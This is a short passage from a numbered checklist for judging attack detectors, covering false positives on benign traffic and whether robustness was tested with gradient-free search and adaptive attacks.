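6. **What happens to benign traffic?** High detection under attack is worthless if the detector flags nearly everything.
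7. **If the rate is low, what else did the researchers try?** A detector has earned some trust if it also withstands a long search without gradients and an attack adapted to its defence.
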